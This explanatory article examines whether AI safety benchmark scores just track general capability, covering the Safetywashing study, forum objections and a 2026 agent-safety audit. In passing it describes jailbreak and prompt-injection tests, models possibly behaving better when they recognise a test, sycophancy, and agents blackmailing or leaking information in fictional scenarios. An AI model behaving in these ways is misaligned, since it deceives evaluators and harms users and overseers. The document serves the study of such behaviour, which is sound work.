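# Do Safety Benchmark Improvements Just Track General Capability?

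## What would it mean for safety scores to just track capability?

AI developers and outside researchers use safety benchmarks, fixed tests that yield a score, to measure how safely a language model behaves. Newer models often score higher on these tests than older ones, but they are also more capable and trained with more computing power. A rising safety score therefore has several possible causes. Asking whether safety scores "just track" capability means asking how much of the rise would have happened without any work aimed at safety.

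OpenAI's September 2026 release of GPT-6 Astra shows the difficulty. The company tested the model with cyber jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's training and extract help with hacking. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described Astra as "significantly more robust than its predecessors" and "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios". On this reasoning, the newer model scores higher on the safety tests, so it is safer.

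That inference leaves out several other differences. Astra is also far more capable than Sol. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports an increase from 83.0% for Sol to 97.6% for Astra on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and from 78.5% to 100% on ExploitBench, where a model must turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI also gave Astra new training against jailbreaks, and credits that training for the higher refusal rate. The choice of prompts may matter too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's safety testing, includes a fixed jailbreak test with prompts generated by other AI models that were instructed to defeat GPT models. OpenAI notes that older models' lower scores on this test are expected because the prompts were meant to break them. If the 91.5% figure is based on similar prompts, part of the gap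 comes from how the prompts were produced.

### Benchmarks, generations and scale

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Every model gets the same tasks, so their scores can be compared. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026), a review of 210 safety benchmarks, points out that benchmarking developed around measuring capability. A capability benchmark, such as FrontierMath or ExploitBench, measures knowledge, reasoning or success at tasks, and is not presented as a measure of safety. A safety benchmark also requires a judgement about what counts as harm. The testing firm Artificial Analysis launched one on December 1 (*Toward a safer future*, 2026), an index of how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. If the index didn't include harmless requests, a model that refused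 everything would get full marks.

Some safety benchmarks report failures, such as the share of attacks that succeed. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) reverses these rates, using the share of attacks that fail instead, so that a higher score always means safer behaviour. It also summarises each model's general capability as a single number, the common component of the model's scores across many capability benchmarks.

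A model family is one developer's line of successive models, such as Google's Gemini Pro, and each model in the line is a generation. Developers usually compare a new generation with the previous one. The main baseline in OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), for example, is GPT-5.2 Thinking, since no GPT-5.3 Thinking exists. The right predecessor is not always obvious. GPT-5.6 Sol was the flagship before Astra, but OpenAI later added GPT-6 Sol to the Astra system card, and its name suggests that it is the closer successor to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also uses "family" for the three models in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which came out together at different prices and speeds, although none succeeds another.

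Scale is the size of the training effort. It covers the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the amount of training data, and the computing power, or compute, used in training. Training text is counted in tokens, which are pieces of text roughly a word long. Ren and colleagues use a common estimate of compute, in which the number of arithmetic operations is 6 × parameters × tokens. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would therefore take about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

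### Rank correlation and confounders

To study the link between safety and capability, researchers take a panel of models, give each model a score of both kinds, and measure how far the two agree. A standard measure is Spearman's rank correlation. One ranks the models on each test and takes, for every model, the difference d between its two ranks. With n models and no ties, the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

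Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, equals 1 when two tests rank the models in the same order and −1 when the orders are opposite. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 1, 3, 2, 4, 5 on safety. Two models' ranks differ by one place, so the sum of squared rank differences, Σd², is 2. With n = 5 models, ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)) = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Ren and colleagues call the correlation between general capability and a safety benchmark the capabilities correlation.

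Rank correlation ignores how far apart the scores are. If every generation in a model family beats the last on both tests, the rank correlation is exactly 1, whatever caused each rise. Sol and Astra are the smallest possible case. Both scores rose, so the correlation is perfect, but with only two models it carries almost no information.

Capability and safety scores can correlate without either affecting the other if a third factor, called a confounder, affects both. For example, a developer whose budget grows can buy more compute and hire more safety researchers. Its capability and safety scores will then rise together even if capability does nothing for safety. Release date often serves as a proxy for such confounders, since budgets, training data and techniques all change over time.

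### Four explanations of a rising score

A model may score higher on a safety test simply because it is more capable. Spotting a disguised harmful request, for example, depends partly on reading comprehension. OpenAI says that in some of its tests on self-harm and violence, no single message reveals the danger, so the model has to infer it from the whole conversation. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) give other examples in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*. A more accurate model makes fewer false statements, so it can do better on a test of truthfulness without being more honest. A model that plans further ahead may avoid irreversible actions. Greater capability can also reduce safety, because greater intelligence makes destructive acts easier.

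Safety scores may also have risen because safety work grew over the same years. OpenAI reports that it has strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch since February 2026. If safety work explains the whole gain, Astra without the new training would have refused about as often as Sol. OpenAI has some evidence that the training had an effect. Half the prompts in the system card's fixed jailbreak test came from an attacker model that had supplied no training data, and Astra's refusal rates on the test were still high. This suggests that Astra had not merely learned to recognise familiar attacks. It is weaker evidence against the capability explanation, since a more capable model might also recognise an unfamiliar attack.

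Safety and capability scores may also be correlated only because both rise over time. If newer web text contains more examples of chatbots declining requests because chatbots have been around longer, models trained on it might refuse more often without any work by a safety team, while more compute makes them more capable. The correlation would be high even though the two increases had separate causes.

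Finally, the same score may mean different things for different generations of models. Prompts that attackers tuned against older models target those models' weaknesses more than the new model's. OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and datasets change over time, and that readers should not generally compare scores across system cards. It has also dropped saturated tests, on which nearly all recent models score close to the maximum. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is or may be in a test, is a subtler problem because the model might behave better in tests than in use. OpenAI lists it among the limits of its alignment results for Astra.

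Nothing stops all four from holding at once.

### Why the causes are hard to separate

A simple equation puts the explanations side by side:

safety score = a + b × capability + c × safety work + error

Here a is a starting level. The coefficient b is the number of points that one more unit of capability adds while safety work stays the same, and c is the number of points that one more unit of safety work adds at equal capability. The error term holds everything else. If capability helps models answer the test, b is above zero, and if safety work helps, c is above zero. If capability and safety scores merely shared a trend, the error term would drift upwards over time. If the test's meaning changed, the equation would no longer hold, because a, b and c would differ from one generation to the next. In its strongest form, the claim that safety scores *just* track capability means that capability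 accounts for the whole rise and c is zero.

A single comparison between two models can't determine both b and c. Astra scored 32.5 points higher than Sol. Suppose, in invented units, that capability rose by 10 between the two models and safety work by 5. Then any b and c with 10b + 5c = 32.5 fit the gain exactly, including b = 3.25 with c = 0, b = 0 with c = 6.5, and b = 1.25 with c = 4.

More models help only if capability and safety work move apart somewhere. Suppose instead that they rise in step with release date, so that safety work always equals k × capability. The equation then becomes

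safety score = a + (b + ck) × capability + error

and the data can fix the sum b + ck but never its parts. A thousand models on the same path would leave the question where it was. Real inputs do not march in perfect step, but coming close is nearly as bad, a problem that statisticians call collinearity. If r is the ordinary correlation between the two inputs, the variance of the estimate of b is 1/(1 − r²) times what it would be with uncorrelated inputs. At r = 0.95 that factor is about 10, and at r = 0.99 about 50.

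Safety work also has no agreed unit of measurement, so an analyst may leave it out and relate safety scores to capability alone. The analyst then estimates b + ck and credits capability with whatever the safety teams achieved. A developer that reports its safety training next to a higher score, without accounting for capability, makes the opposite mistake.

The equation is also too simple because it adds capability and safety work as if they had separate effects. OpenAI writes that reasoning helps its models follow the policies it has set for them. If so, the same safety training has a larger effect in a more capable model, and part of the gain comes from the combination. A term for capability × safety work would account for this, but it would add a third unknown.

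### Three senses of "track"

In the loosest sense, safety scores track capability if the two are correlated, meaning models with higher capability scores also tend to have higher safety scores. This describes how models rank on the two scores, so in this sense capability scores track safety scores equally well.

Saying that capability *produces* the safety score is a much stronger claim. It means that the score would go up if a developer raised capability without changing its safety work (b is above zero). A correlation alone can't establish this, because the claim is about a model that the developer may never have built.

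"Track" can also mean that safety and capability move together in the long run. They may diverge for a generation or two, but the gap closes again. This can happen even if capability does not directly raise the safety score. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its set of rules for dangerous capabilities, requires stronger safeguards once a model reaches the level it calls Critical. Astra reached that level in cybersecurity, and OpenAI held back parts of its development and release while it strengthened the protections. A developer that did this at every step would keep safety in line with capability through its own policy, with b at zero and all the gain coming through c. Capability may also directly produce the gains on a test for several generations without a long-run link, because the test saturates and the score stops rising while capability continues to rise.

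### Differential and absolute safety

Differential safety progress is improvement in safety beyond what the rise in capability would bring. In the equation, it is the change in the safety score minus b × the change in capability. With the invented units above, the same raw gain in Astra's safety score would be a differential gain of 20 points if b were 1.25 and zero if b were 3.25.

Hendrycks and Mazeika explain the idea with three models. Model A is the starting point. Model B does better on a safety metric at the same capability, while model C does better on both safety and capability. They consider B the clearer improvement, because added capability can help or harm safety, and they want safety research to improve safety by more than would have happened by default. They therefore ask researchers to report a method's effect on both safety and capability. Ren and colleagues use the word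 "safetywashing" for presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety.

Differential progress is distinct from absolute safety, which is how much harm a model is likely to do in actual use. A gain that came entirely from capability would not be differential progress, but users might still see fewer harmful answers. Whether to call that safety is a separate dispute. A model can also do better on every safety test and be more dangerous. Yu and colleagues observe that one may judge GPT-5 less safe than GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, because GPT-2 could not produce something like a weapon design.

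In April 2026 Anthropic made a similar judgement about its own model, Claude Mythos Preview. It described the model as its best-aligned to date (the one that best keeps to the behaviour its developer intends) on essentially every dimension it could measure, but thought it probably also posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model it had released. Anthropic compared it to a seasoned mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but leads clients up harder and more remote climbs. A more capable model does more damage on the rare occasions when it goes wrong, and it often works in ways that users find harder to follow. People also give it more freedom and watch it less. Scores on a test of how often models misbehave can therefore improve from one generation to the next while these other sources of risk grow.

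## What did the 2024 safetywashing study find?

Much of the debate goes back to *Safetywashing*, a paper released in July 2024 by Ren and colleagues, most of them at the Center for AI Safety. It later appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. They collected about thirty benchmarks that researchers or developers had treated as measures of safety and computed each one's capabilities correlation. Around half closely tracked general capability.

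Until then, people had mostly relied on verbal arguments to answer such questions. For instance, one could argue that scale will solve the problem of resistance to attack because a very intelligent model won't fall for crude tricks, or that it won't because attackers get smarter too. Ren and colleagues set out arguments of this kind for most of the areas they studied, called them dubious, and instead measured whether test scores rose with capability. Scores on some tests of resistance to attack did and others didn't, which neither argument had predicted.

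### One capability score from twelve benchmarks

The study used a panel of 27 base models, which are trained only to predict text, and a panel of 26 chat models, which are trained further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. All were open models that anyone could download, from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Falcon, Gemma, Yi, DeepSeek and DBRX families. Ren and colleagues excluded closed models such as GPT-4o from the main analysis because many of the tests need the probability a model assigns to each possible answer, which was hard to get from closed models.

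The study tested every model on twelve capability benchmarks, including MMLU (exam questions from many subjects), GSM8K (school mathematics problems), MedQA (medical exam questions) and several tests of common sense. The scores form a matrix with one row per model and one column per benchmark, which is 26 by 12 for the chat models.

The next step is to standardise each column by subtracting its mean from every score and dividing the result by its standard deviation, which gives each benchmark a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Without this step, a benchmark with widely spread scores would count for more than one with closely grouped scores.

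Principal component analysis then finds the weighted sum of the twelve columns on which the models differ most, called the first principal component. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, illustrate the technique with 88 fossil teeth from an early mammal, each with nine measurements of length, height and width. Big teeth tend to be big on all nine, so the first principal component gives all nine measurements weights of the same sign and amounts to overall size. It accounts for 78.8% of the variation. The next component, which reflects shape, accounts for another 16.7%.

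Capability benchmarks behave much like the teeth, since a model that does well on one usually does well on the others. The capability score is the models' equivalent of overall size:

capability score of model i = w₁zᵢ₁ + w₂zᵢ₂ + … + w₁₂zᵢ₁₂

Here zᵢⱼ is model i's standardised score on benchmark j, and wⱼ is that benchmark's weight. The squared weights must add up to 1, because otherwise choosing bigger weights could increase the variance without limit.

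The first component accounts for 70.8% of the variance across the twelve benchmarks in the chat panel and 78.3% in the base panel. Each standardised benchmark has a variance of 1, so 70.8% of the total equals the variance of about eight and a half benchmarks. This share is about what one would expect given how strongly the benchmarks correlate. Ren and colleagues report a mean correlation of 0.675 (written as 67.5%) between pairs of capability benchmarks in chat models. If every pair correlated at that level, the first component's share would be (1 + 11 × 0.675)/12, or 70.2%.

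A score of zero is the panel's average, and the weights also come from the panel, so adding or removing models changes every model's score. Among the chat models, Mixtral 8x22B scored highest, at 4.85, and the smallest Qwen 1.5 model, with half a billion parameters, scored lowest, at −7.56. Llama 3 8B scored 1.10, close to the 1.21 of Llama 2 70B, a previous-generation model with nearly nine times as many parameters.

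Once they had a capability score for each model, Ren and colleagues ran the same models on the safety benchmarks and computed each benchmark's capabilities correlation. As a check, they repeated the calculation for 21 of the 26 chat models using training compute instead of the capability score, because compute doesn't depend on anyone's choice of capability tests. The two calculations mostly agree, as expected, since compute and the capability score correlate at 96.5% among the base models.

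As reference points for a high correlation, *Safetywashing* cites the 81.5% correlation between the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams meant to measure the same thing, and the 67.5% correlation between capability benchmarks. On the paper's interpretation, a safety benchmark whose correlation with general capability is near these levels is hard to distinguish from another capability test. The paper classes correlations below 40% as low.

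### Which safety benchmarks followed capability

The results for chat models cover the whole range:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability | Correlation with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | questions about long passages | 88.8% | 91.6% |
| ETHICS | recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| ANLI | reasoning questions that fooled older models | 81.5% | 86.1% |
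| TruthfulQA | avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| MT-Bench | quality of conversation, as another model grades it | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| GPQA | graduate-level science questions | 77.7% | 77.2% |
| Chatbot Arena | which of two answers users prefer | 62.1% | 61.5% |
| Discrim-Eval | equal treatment of groups in decisions | 33.2% | 34.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% | 2.8% |
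| GCG | resisting machine-made strings of text that break safeguards | −28.4% | −9.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | resisting jailbreaks that people wrote | −31.4% | −15.2% |
| BBQ, ambiguous | not guessing from stereotypes | −37.3% | −17.5% |
| MACHIAVELLI | avoiding ruthless behaviour in text games | −49.9% | −31.6% |
| Sycophancy | not repeating the user's opinions back | −66.8% | −66.8% |
| WMDP, chemistry | lacking knowledge useful for chemical weapons | −81.1% | −83.0% |
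| WMDP, cybersecurity | lacking knowledge useful for cyberattacks | −86.0% | −85.7% |
| WMDP, biology | lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% | −91.1% |

The tests at the top mostly measure whether a model knows or can work out the right answer. ETHICS, for example, tests whether a model recognises that an act is wrong, and more knowledgeable models do this better. MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure what a model tends to do, and more capable chat models did worse on them. Ren and colleagues suggest this split between knowledge and propensity as a possible pattern, but warn against relying on it instead of measuring.

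BBQ, a test of social bias, has two halves that correlate very differently with general capability, so it matters which one a developer reports. In the ambiguous questions, the text doesn't state which of two people did something, and a model should decline to guess. In the disambiguated questions, the text gives the answer, so the task is reading comprehension. The disambiguated half has a 76.8% correlation with capability, compared with −37.3% for the ambiguous half. BBQ presented the disambiguated questions as a point of comparison, but Ren and colleagues found that Google DeepMind listed scores on them among the safety results for its Gemma models.

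TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions, shows a similar pattern. The 81.2% comes from a multiple-choice version. When models wrote their own answers and GPT-4o judged only whether these were true, the correlation for chat models was 32.8%. A model can do well on that measure by answering that it has no comment. When the answers also had to be informative, the correlation rose to 72.9%. TurnTrout (2025) later reported in *Gaming TruthfulQA* that a simple decision tree could answer 79.6% of the original multiple-choice questions correctly without seeing the question text. More capable models may therefore have scored higher partly because they were better at spotting the odd answer out.

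A negative correlation for WMDP is almost automatic, because WMDP is a multiple-choice knowledge test with an inverted score, so a model gets a better safety score by knowing less. MMLU, an ordinary knowledge test, correlates with the capability score at 83.2%, and inverting it would give −83.2%. Ren and colleagues call the sign obvious. Still, the result means that nobody can present a larger model as an improvement on this test, and a developer has to remove or block the knowledge to get a better score.

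Jailbreak tests are more informative, especially when base models are compared with chat models. Resistance to human-written jailbreaks had a −79.2% correlation with capability in base models, but only −31.4% in chat models. For plain harmful requests, the correlation also weakened, from −65.5% to −18.2%. Base models have had no training to refuse, so a weak one probably "resists" mostly by failing to write anything usable, while a strong one answers. Chat training seems to have weakened this correlation, which is indirect evidence that safety training has an effect, though chat training also changes much besides refusals.

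Ren and colleagues say that their findings generally don't change much between base and chat models. The high correlations don't, but some of the low ones change sign, so a benchmark's capabilities correlation can depend on which type of model is tested. The correlation for the ambiguous half of BBQ goes from +30.8% in base models to −37.3% in chat models, and the one for CrowS-Pairs goes from −31.6% to +28.5%.

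Sampling error could account for some of these reversals. If the 26 chat models were independent draws, the 95% interval would run from roughly −60% to +10% for a correlation of −31.4%, and from about 60% to 90% for one of 81.2%. The high correlations are therefore still high after allowing for sampling error, but a "low" one could be anything from slightly positive to fairly strongly negative. The models are also not independent, since eight of the 26 are Qwen 1.5 models. *Safety, or Just Capability?*, a 2026 audit of agent-safety benchmarks, shows how much a small panel can mislead. It found that the rank correlation between two safety tests was −0.64 across seven models and +0.02 across eighteen.

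The headline figure of "around half" also depends on what counts as a safety benchmark. The study included GPQA and QuALITY because researchers had used them in experiments on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work people can't fully check. It included MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena because some researchers equate alignment with satisfying human preferences. GPQA's graduate-level science questions unsurprisingly measure capability. Without such tests the share would be smaller, although ETHICS, TruthfulQA and SafetyBench (71.7%), a multiple-choice test, would still correlate highly with capability. One of these benchmarks came from the study's own team, since Hendrycks, its senior author, was also first author of ETHICS. MACHIAVELLI, WMDP and the benchmark behind the jailbreak tests also share authors with the study, which found them distinct from capability.

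### Why the Brier score follows accuracy

Calibration is the clearest case, because simple algebra explains the correlation. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be correct. Calibration matters for safety because people need to know when to distrust a model.

A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability a model gave and what turned out to be true. Lower is better. Take all the answers to which a model assigned confidence c, and let q be the share of them that were correct. A correct answer contributes (1 − c)² and a wrong one c², so the average for this group is

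q(1 − c)² + (1 − q)c² = (q − c)² + q(1 − q).

The term (q − c)² is the calibration error, which is zero when confidence matches the hit rate. The term q(1 − q), called refinement, doesn't contain the model's stated confidence for the group. It is largest when the model is right half the time and shrinks towards zero as its accuracy approaches 100%.

Suppose model A assigns 60% confidence to every answer and gets 60% right. Its calibration term is 0, its refinement term is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and its Brier score is 0.24. Model B assigns 100% confidence to every answer and gets 90% right. Its calibration term is 0.1² = 0.01, its refinement term is 0.09, and its Brier score is 0.10. Model B has a much better (lower) Brier score, even though its confidence is 10 percentage points too high and model A's confidence matches its accuracy.

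The alternative is RMS calibration error, the square root of the average calibration term, which leaves out refinement. On this measure, A scores 0 and B scores 0.1, so A is better. Ren and colleagues compared both measures with accuracy on the same questions, after reversing the scores so that higher meant better. In chat models on MMLU, the correlation with accuracy was 95.5% for the Brier score and 20.1% for RMS calibration error. The correlations were similar for image classifiers, at 98.5% and 15.2%.

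The separation was clearer on some datasets than on others. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, RMS calibration error correlated with accuracy at 47.9% in chat models, above the study's 40% threshold. The correlation fell to −7.0% after a standard adjustment of the models' confidence levels. Even so, the gap between the two measures was large on every dataset in the study.

The Brier score is still useful for comparing two ways of calibrating a single model. If the model's accuracy doesn't change, a lower score does reflect better calibration. The score is misleading for comparisons between different models, such as those developers make when they announce a new generation. RMS calibration error can also reveal a decline in calibration that the Brier score would tend to hide. It was on average 11.5% higher in chat models than in base models, so the training that made them better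 assistants also made their confidence less reliable.

### What the study recommends

Ren and colleagues ask anyone who proposes a safety benchmark to report its capabilities correlation, and to look for safety properties that don't simply rise with capability. They argue that developers should not claim improved safety without differential progress, and should stop citing benchmarks that correlate highly with capabilities as evidence of safety progress. They also recommend that developers recheck the correlations regularly, because new training methods can change them.

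It is safer to build a control for general capability into the benchmark, as RMS calibration error does by dropping the refinement term, than to keep the existing benchmarks and ask researchers to hold the model fixed whenever they compare safety methods. According to the study, such norms don't last. Early research on how blurred or noisy pictures affect image classifiers used measures that controlled for general capability, but later work gradually returned to measures that didn't.

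Several members of the team later tried this for honesty in *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025). It compares what a model says under pressure to lie with what it says when asked neutrally, so that a model can't score better just by knowing more. Across 27 models, training compute correlated positively with accuracy (87.3%) and negatively with honesty (−59.9%).

In *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a forum post accompanying the study, adamk, Ren and colleagues (2024) also recommended that safety researchers work on problems that persist or get worse as models become more capable. They argued that problems that shrink can be left to capability researchers. The title refers to an essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton, who observed that methods that can use growing compute keep overtaking methods tuned to a fixed amount of it.

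A high correlation between a safety benchmark and general capability could be the result of successful safety work. The post describes the ideal safety technique as one that makes safety properties rise with capability, so that every more capable model is automatically safer. If researchers found such a technique and every developer adopted it, the relevant benchmarks would become more correlated with capability.

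### Objections from the forum

Readers raised two main objections in the comments on the post by adamk and colleagues. One, from a user called shash42, was that the correlations may reflect the history of AI more than the benchmarks themselves. More capable models tend to come out later, when their developers can draw on more safety research, and that alone would make both scores rise together. The negative results could likewise change with developers' practices. If developers began to remove hazardous knowledge from their newest models, WMDP scores would start to correlate positively with capability. Someone could also deliberately lower a benchmark's correlation by including more models that had received special safety treatment.

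Replying for the team, adamk largely agreed, saying that the correlations do not establish a causal connection and depend on the models and capability tests used. The team did not expect them to hold for more capable models or for models with new kinds of safety training. adamk defended them as a practical starting point for identifying which problems will persist with scale, and thought the method made most sense among models trained with the same mix of techniques, or even within one model family. An earlier draft had discussed that idea at more length.

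A stronger reply is possible for the high correlations. The eight Qwen 1.5 chat models belong to one generation and differ mainly in size, yet their capability scores run from −7.56 to 2.46, about four-fifths of the range of the whole panel, so release date can explain little of that spread. Base models have not had the safety training that chat models receive, yet among them ETHICS still correlates with capability at 70.3%, TruthfulQA at 69.7% and MT-Bench at 64.2%. Neither later release nor more safety training is likely to be the main reason for these figures, although Ren and colleagues did not remove release date from the scores to test this directly.

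The study mostly compares large models with small ones from about the same period. This limits what it can show about progress over time, because successive flagship models differ in much more than size.

A user called nostalgebraist raised a different problem. One of the study's diagrams describes a benchmark as open to safetywashing if it has both a high correlation with capability and a high slope, but the methods section never defines slope. If it means the slope of the regression line, then for the ordinary correlation r

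slope = r × (spread of safety scores / spread of capability scores),

where spread means standard deviation. Once the correlation is known, the slope adds only information about how widely the scores vary. nostalgebraist suggested reporting that variation directly, or else reporting the slope alone, since what makes a benchmark useful for safetywashing is that its score goes up a lot when capability does.

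Two safety tests could both rank the models exactly as the capability score does, yet differ widely in their range of scores. Suppose the weakest model gets 50 points and the strongest 52 on one test, while on the other they get 50 and 90. Both tests have a rank correlation of 100%, but greater capability would give a developer a gain worth advertising only on the second. On the first, a safety technique that added ten points would stand out. The slope of safety score against capability estimates b + ck in the earlier equation, which can't be calculated from a rank correlation.

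adamk replied that the team hadn't thought closely about which of the two was preferable, and had used correlations to have one standard measure across benchmarks. adamk agreed that variance was the more natural way to express the point about low slopes. If scores barely change as capability rises, a targeted safety method will usually produce a disproportionately large gain, though not always. MACHIAVELLI scores in the study hardly differed between models, so the benchmark's −49.9% correlation reflects the order of models with nearly equal scores.

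shash42 asked why the team used principal components instead of averaging the capability benchmarks. adamk answered that principal components give more weight to benchmarks that separate the models better, but suspected that a plain average would lead to very similar conclusions.

### A panel from 2023 and 2024

The study's figures describe models that are now long out of date and were already behind the frontier when it came out. In an appendix, Ren and colleagues recalculated the capability scores with GPT-4o included and found a clear gap between it and every open model in the panel. GPT-4o also scored 100% on COPA and 95.8% on PIQA, two of the twelve capability benchmarks, so those two were of little use for distinguishing stronger models.

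Correlations with capability had changed before as models improved. When TruthfulQA first appeared, larger models did worse on it because they had absorbed more of the misconceptions in their training text. By 2024 the trend had reversed, and TruthfulQA was one of the study's main examples of a benchmark that tracks capability. adamk and colleagues thought it reasonable to predict the same reversal for sycophancy.

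## Do the correlations hold for newer models and for agents?

Language models increasingly work as agents, which carry out tasks in many steps using tools such as a web browser, an email account or a company's files. An agent can cause harm through its actions as well as its writing, but most tests in the 2024 study had models answer questions. The most direct follow-up, the July 2026 audit *Safety, or Just Capability?*, covers four agent-safety benchmarks and up to 22 models from nine developers, released in 2024 and 2025.

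R-Judge, one of the four benchmarks, has the model read 571 stored records of agents at work and label each one safe or unsafe. In InjecAgent and AgentDojo, the model acts as an agent itself, and an attacker has planted instructions in the data its tools return (prompt injection). Its score is the share of these attacks that fail. AgentHarm sets 44 harmful tasks of several steps each, and a model's safety score is higher the less of them it completes. The researchers have AgentDojo results for only five models, too few to use. Eighteen models have scores on all of the other three benchmarks.

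The audit measures general capability more narrowly than the 2024 study did, as the average of a model's standardised scores on MMLU and GPQA. This composite reflects knowledge and reasoning on exam questions, but not planning or the use of tools. (The 2024 study had counted GPQA among its safety benchmarks.)

The researchers also collected three outcomes from other tests. The first is success on 40 retail tasks from τ²-bench, in which an agent deals with a simulated user. The second is how often a model avoids blackmail or leaking information across 100 decisions in fictional scenarios. The last is how safely it responds to 50 forbidden requests under three published jailbreaks.

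### Capability and safety on two panels

The table shows how the capability composite correlates with each outcome. In July 2026 the researchers enlarged the panel to 41 models from twelve developers and repeated the two safety tests, but not the retail tasks.

| Outcome | First panel | Expanded panel | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing retail tasks | +0.60 (20 models) | not repeated | none |
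| Avoiding blackmail and leaks | −0.44 (21 models) | −0.16 (40 models) | −0.25 to +0.78 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | +0.08 (21 models) | +0.34 (41 models) | −0.14 to +0.69 |

On the first panel, more capable models completed more tasks but also tended to blackmail and leak more, with large exceptions. The reasoning model o3-mini, one of the most capable in the panel, blackmailed or leaked in 1% of decisions, and Mistral-Large did so in 85%. The −0.44 correlation is uncertain, with a 95% interval from −0.85 to +0.09. Its difference from the correlation for task success is much more certain. On the 20 models with both scores, that difference is 1.00, with an interval from 0.49 to 1.48. MMLU and GPQA scores help predict whether an agent finishes its work, but they don't predict good conduct in the same way.

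In the expanded panel, the negative correlation is weaker and the correlation for jailbreaks is modestly positive (interval +0.03 to +0.60). Neither change is clear, since the intervals for both changes include zero. Among the added models, the correlation for blackmail and leaks was +0.54 in a first batch of six and +0.01 in a second batch of thirteen. The researchers planned the second batch after seeing the results of the first, and they treat all of these analyses as exploratory.

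In the 2024 study, resistance to human-written jailbreaks had a correlation of −0.31 with capability among chat models. The positive correlation in 2026 would be expected if developers had since put more safety training into their strongest models, as shash42 suggested they might. But the two studies used different jailbreaks, models and measures of capability, so the difference in sign is only weak evidence that this happened.

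### How small panels mislead

Two correlations in the audit weakened as the researchers added models. Among the first seven models, those that were better at leaving harmless R-Judge records alone did worse on AgentHarm, with the correlation of −0.64 mentioned earlier. The researchers initially took this for a trade-off between two kinds of safety. With eighteen models the correlation was +0.02, though leaving out a single developer can move it anywhere from −0.22 to +0.39. The correlation between MMLU and the same R-Judge score fell from 0.85 on nine models to 0.16 on twenty.

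Chance alone could explain the trade-off. The researchers drew random sets of seven from their eighteen models, and a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. Seven independent models would show a correlation that strong about as often if there were no underlying relation.

A rough formula gives the smallest correlation that a panel of n models can reliably detect:

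artanh(ρ) ≈ 2.8/√(n − 3)

Artanh, the inverse hyperbolic tangent, rescales correlations so that the sampling error is about 1/√(n − 3) whatever the true correlation. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the usual 5% significance level, and 0.84, for an 80% chance of detection. With 18 models the right-hand side is 0.72, so ρ is about 0.62, the same figure that *Safety, or Just Capability?* reports. With 41 models ρ is about 0.43, and detecting a correlation of 0.3 would take about 85 models. These figures are optimistic because they assume the models are independent, but models from one developer tend to resemble each other.

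Panels of this size can therefore reveal a very strong correlation but can't rule out a moderate one. For example, after accounting for capability, the researchers found no significant correlation between any of the three safety benchmarks and success on the retail tasks. The largest correlation had a magnitude of 0.23, but they would probably have missed a real correlation of 0.4 too.

### Which score a benchmark reports

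R-Judge's official score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right) and recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches). In the audit's copy of the test, 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A program that answers "unsafe" every time has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527, so

F1 = 2 × 0.527 × 1/(0.527 + 1) = 0.690.

This beats five of the 21 models with usable results, even though all five distinguish safe records from unsafe ones to some extent and the program doesn't.

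Two other scores take account of the safe records. Specificity is the share of safe records that the model labels safe, and balanced accuracy is the average of recall and specificity. How far R-Judge appears to measure capability depends on which score one uses:

| R-Judge score | Correlation with MMLU | Correlation with GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | +0.76 | +0.62 |
| Balanced accuracy | +0.71 | +0.49 |
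| Recall | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| Specificity | +0.16 | +0.07 |

Balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity, correlates more strongly with capability than either score does alone. This is probably because models differ in how readily they answer "unsafe". Llama 3.1 8B labelled almost everything unsafe, which gave it nearly perfect recall but a specificity of 0.04. The far more capable o3-mini had a specificity of 0.97, but its recall works out to about 0.55. Answering "unsafe" more readily raises recall and lowers specificity, so each score reflects both this tendency and the model's ability to tell safe records from unsafe ones. Averaging the two scores cancels much of the tendency's effect and leaves the ability, which is greater in more capable models. On balanced accuracy, o3-mini scores 0.76 and Llama 3.1 8B scores 0.52, while both score about 0.70 on F1.

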